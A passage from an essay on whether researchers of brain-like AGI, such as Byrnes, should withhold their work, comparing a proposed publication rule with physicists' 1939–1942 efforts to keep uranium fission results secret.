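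Leake's rule would also affect Byrnes's published work on social drives. In the discussion she made an exception for research that is mostly about what goals an AI should have, not how to give it those goals. Much of his theory of compassion is about how a brain produces the feeling, so it is unclear whether the exception covers it. She said she wanted people to weigh the decision instead of publishing by habit, and most of her critics accepted that aim. One proposed small working groups that discuss research internally and then release it in stages.

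### Physicists and the uranium secret

Physicists tried something similar in 1939, soon after learning that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. In February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep such results out of print. Joliot's group detected the neutrons and published the finding in *Nature* in March.

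Szilard and his friends tried again by telegram. Historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes how they won promises of cooperation in Britain and the United States but not from Joliot. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since American newspapers had already reported related work. In April his group published an estimate of 3.5 new neutrons for each split nucleus, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. The Americans then had little reason to hold back their own results.

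This is the table's case of one unconcerned person among several careful ones. Szilard needed only a few laboratories to agree, but he needed all of them, and the one in Paris refused. In late April, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the uses of uranium, and those in Hamburg told the army that it might yield an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. Silence in Paris might not have delayed these letters for long, because German chemists had discovered the splitting of uranium and several groups measured the neutrons within weeks of one another.

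In the spring of 1940 Szilard succeeded in keeping a result secret. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, had found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi disliked secrecy and objected strongly, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, supported Szilard. This time the people who knew the result worked at one university, war had begun in Europe, and one person in authority could settle the matter.

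Gregory Breit, another American physicist, soon extended the practice to the journals. Editors sent papers on uranium to a committee, which advised whether to delay publication, and authors could keep the original submission date to prove they were first. In June 1940, before the system was fully in place, *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Breit's committee is the closest example in this history of the review board Byrnes hoped for. It worked because there were few journals, the editors cooperated and authors lost little by waiting.

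In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, probably because his samples were impure. The German project relied on heavy water from Norway instead, and Allied attacks on the supply later held it back. A common account is that if Fermi had published his graphite measurement, Bothe would have checked his own and Germany would have built a reactor.

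The historian Mark Walker, who worked from the German project's records, gives secrecy less credit. Another physicist in Germany, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized that impurities could explain the poor result. Army officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, while heavy water seemed available. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war, and Germany never built the industry needed to make them. Fermi's figure might have strengthened the case for graphite, but Germany probably still would not have built a bomb.

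Silence also attracted attention in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from Western journals, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter was not the only warning. A single writer's silence about the cortex would be much harder to notice, because no steady flow of papers would stop.

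The physicists had advantages that neuroscientists lack. Any specialist could see the importance of the measurement Fermi withheld, but Byrnes couldn't be sure that the guesses he withheld were right. Most of the physicists who kept quiet in 1940 feared Hitler, and many were refugees from Europe. Researchers on the cortex have no such common fear, and some, such as Clay at the Thousand Brains Project, think openness is safer. A few editors also can't control publication when anyone can post a theory or working code online.

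Szilard's aim also differed from Byrnes's. Szilard wanted to keep the graphite result from Germany while the Americans used it, and Fermi's team had a graphite reactor running by December 1942. The Americans kept their work secret while speeding it up, and the government soon took charge of the secrecy and could punish anyone who broke it. Byrnes doesn't want anyone, including his own colleagues, to build brain-like AGI yet, so there is no group that he could safely let use a finished theory of the cortex.
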